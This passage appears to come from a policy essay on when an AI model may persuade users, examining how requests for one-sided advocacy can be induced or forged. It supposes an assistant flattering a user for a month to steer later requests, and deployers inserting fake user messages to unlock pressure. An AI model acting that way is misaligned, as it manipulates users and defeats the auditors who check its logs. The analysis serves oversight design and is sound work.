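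Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules. It thinks clear rules make most sense when errors are serious enough that behaviour must be predictable and easy to evaluate, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when people would have an incentive to manipulate a model that lacked firm commitments. The concern about robustness supports a rule that a model should argue for one political side only when asked, because a model that decided for itself when a user would benefit from hearing only one side could get this wrong in millions of conversations at once.

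### Induced and forged requests

An auditor can see only the sentence a user typed, which is evidence of a request but doesn't settle whether there was one. If an assistant flatters a user for a month and the user then asks it what to think about the election, the log for that day will look in order. The auditor would have to examine the whole month, including how the assistant influenced the user, which the request rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

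Deployers can also produce requests more directly. OpenAI explains that developers may send its models any sequence of messages, including messages labelled as the user's, and that in such products the model can't determine whether a user distinct from the developer exists. A gym could therefore insert "Be as tough on me as you like" above a member's first question, and the model couldn't detect that she never wrote it. OpenAI's rules give text in a web page or quoted document no authority by default, which guards against outsiders, but they can't guard in the same way against the business that assembles the conversation.

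Even an accurate log may not show whom the user wants to persuade. "Write something that will change my mind about the vote" and "Write something that will change my mother's mind about the vote" differ by one word, and a user who has been refused once can easily leave it out.

The more a request permits, the more a deployer gains by obtaining one. If an app could use guilt only on people who asked for it, its designers would soon test which button gets the most people to ask. Anthropic's third condition then counts against the request rule, at least for deception and the exploitation of weaknesses, because under a firm limit on methods, an engineered request would permit neither. For one-sided but truthful advocacy, an engineered request achieves less, and a heading on the page undoes much of the damage.

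An auditor can also rely more easily on the absence of a request for persuasion than on the presence of one. If a user asked for a neutral summary and got advocacy, the auditor can see the fault in the log, and nothing in the user's history is likely to excuse it. If the log contains a request for pressure, the auditor still has to find out who wrote it, what came before it and who was to be pressured. A company could make this easier by keeping the user's original words, asking her for confirmation in a message that the deployer can't edit, and recording when she told the assistant to stop.
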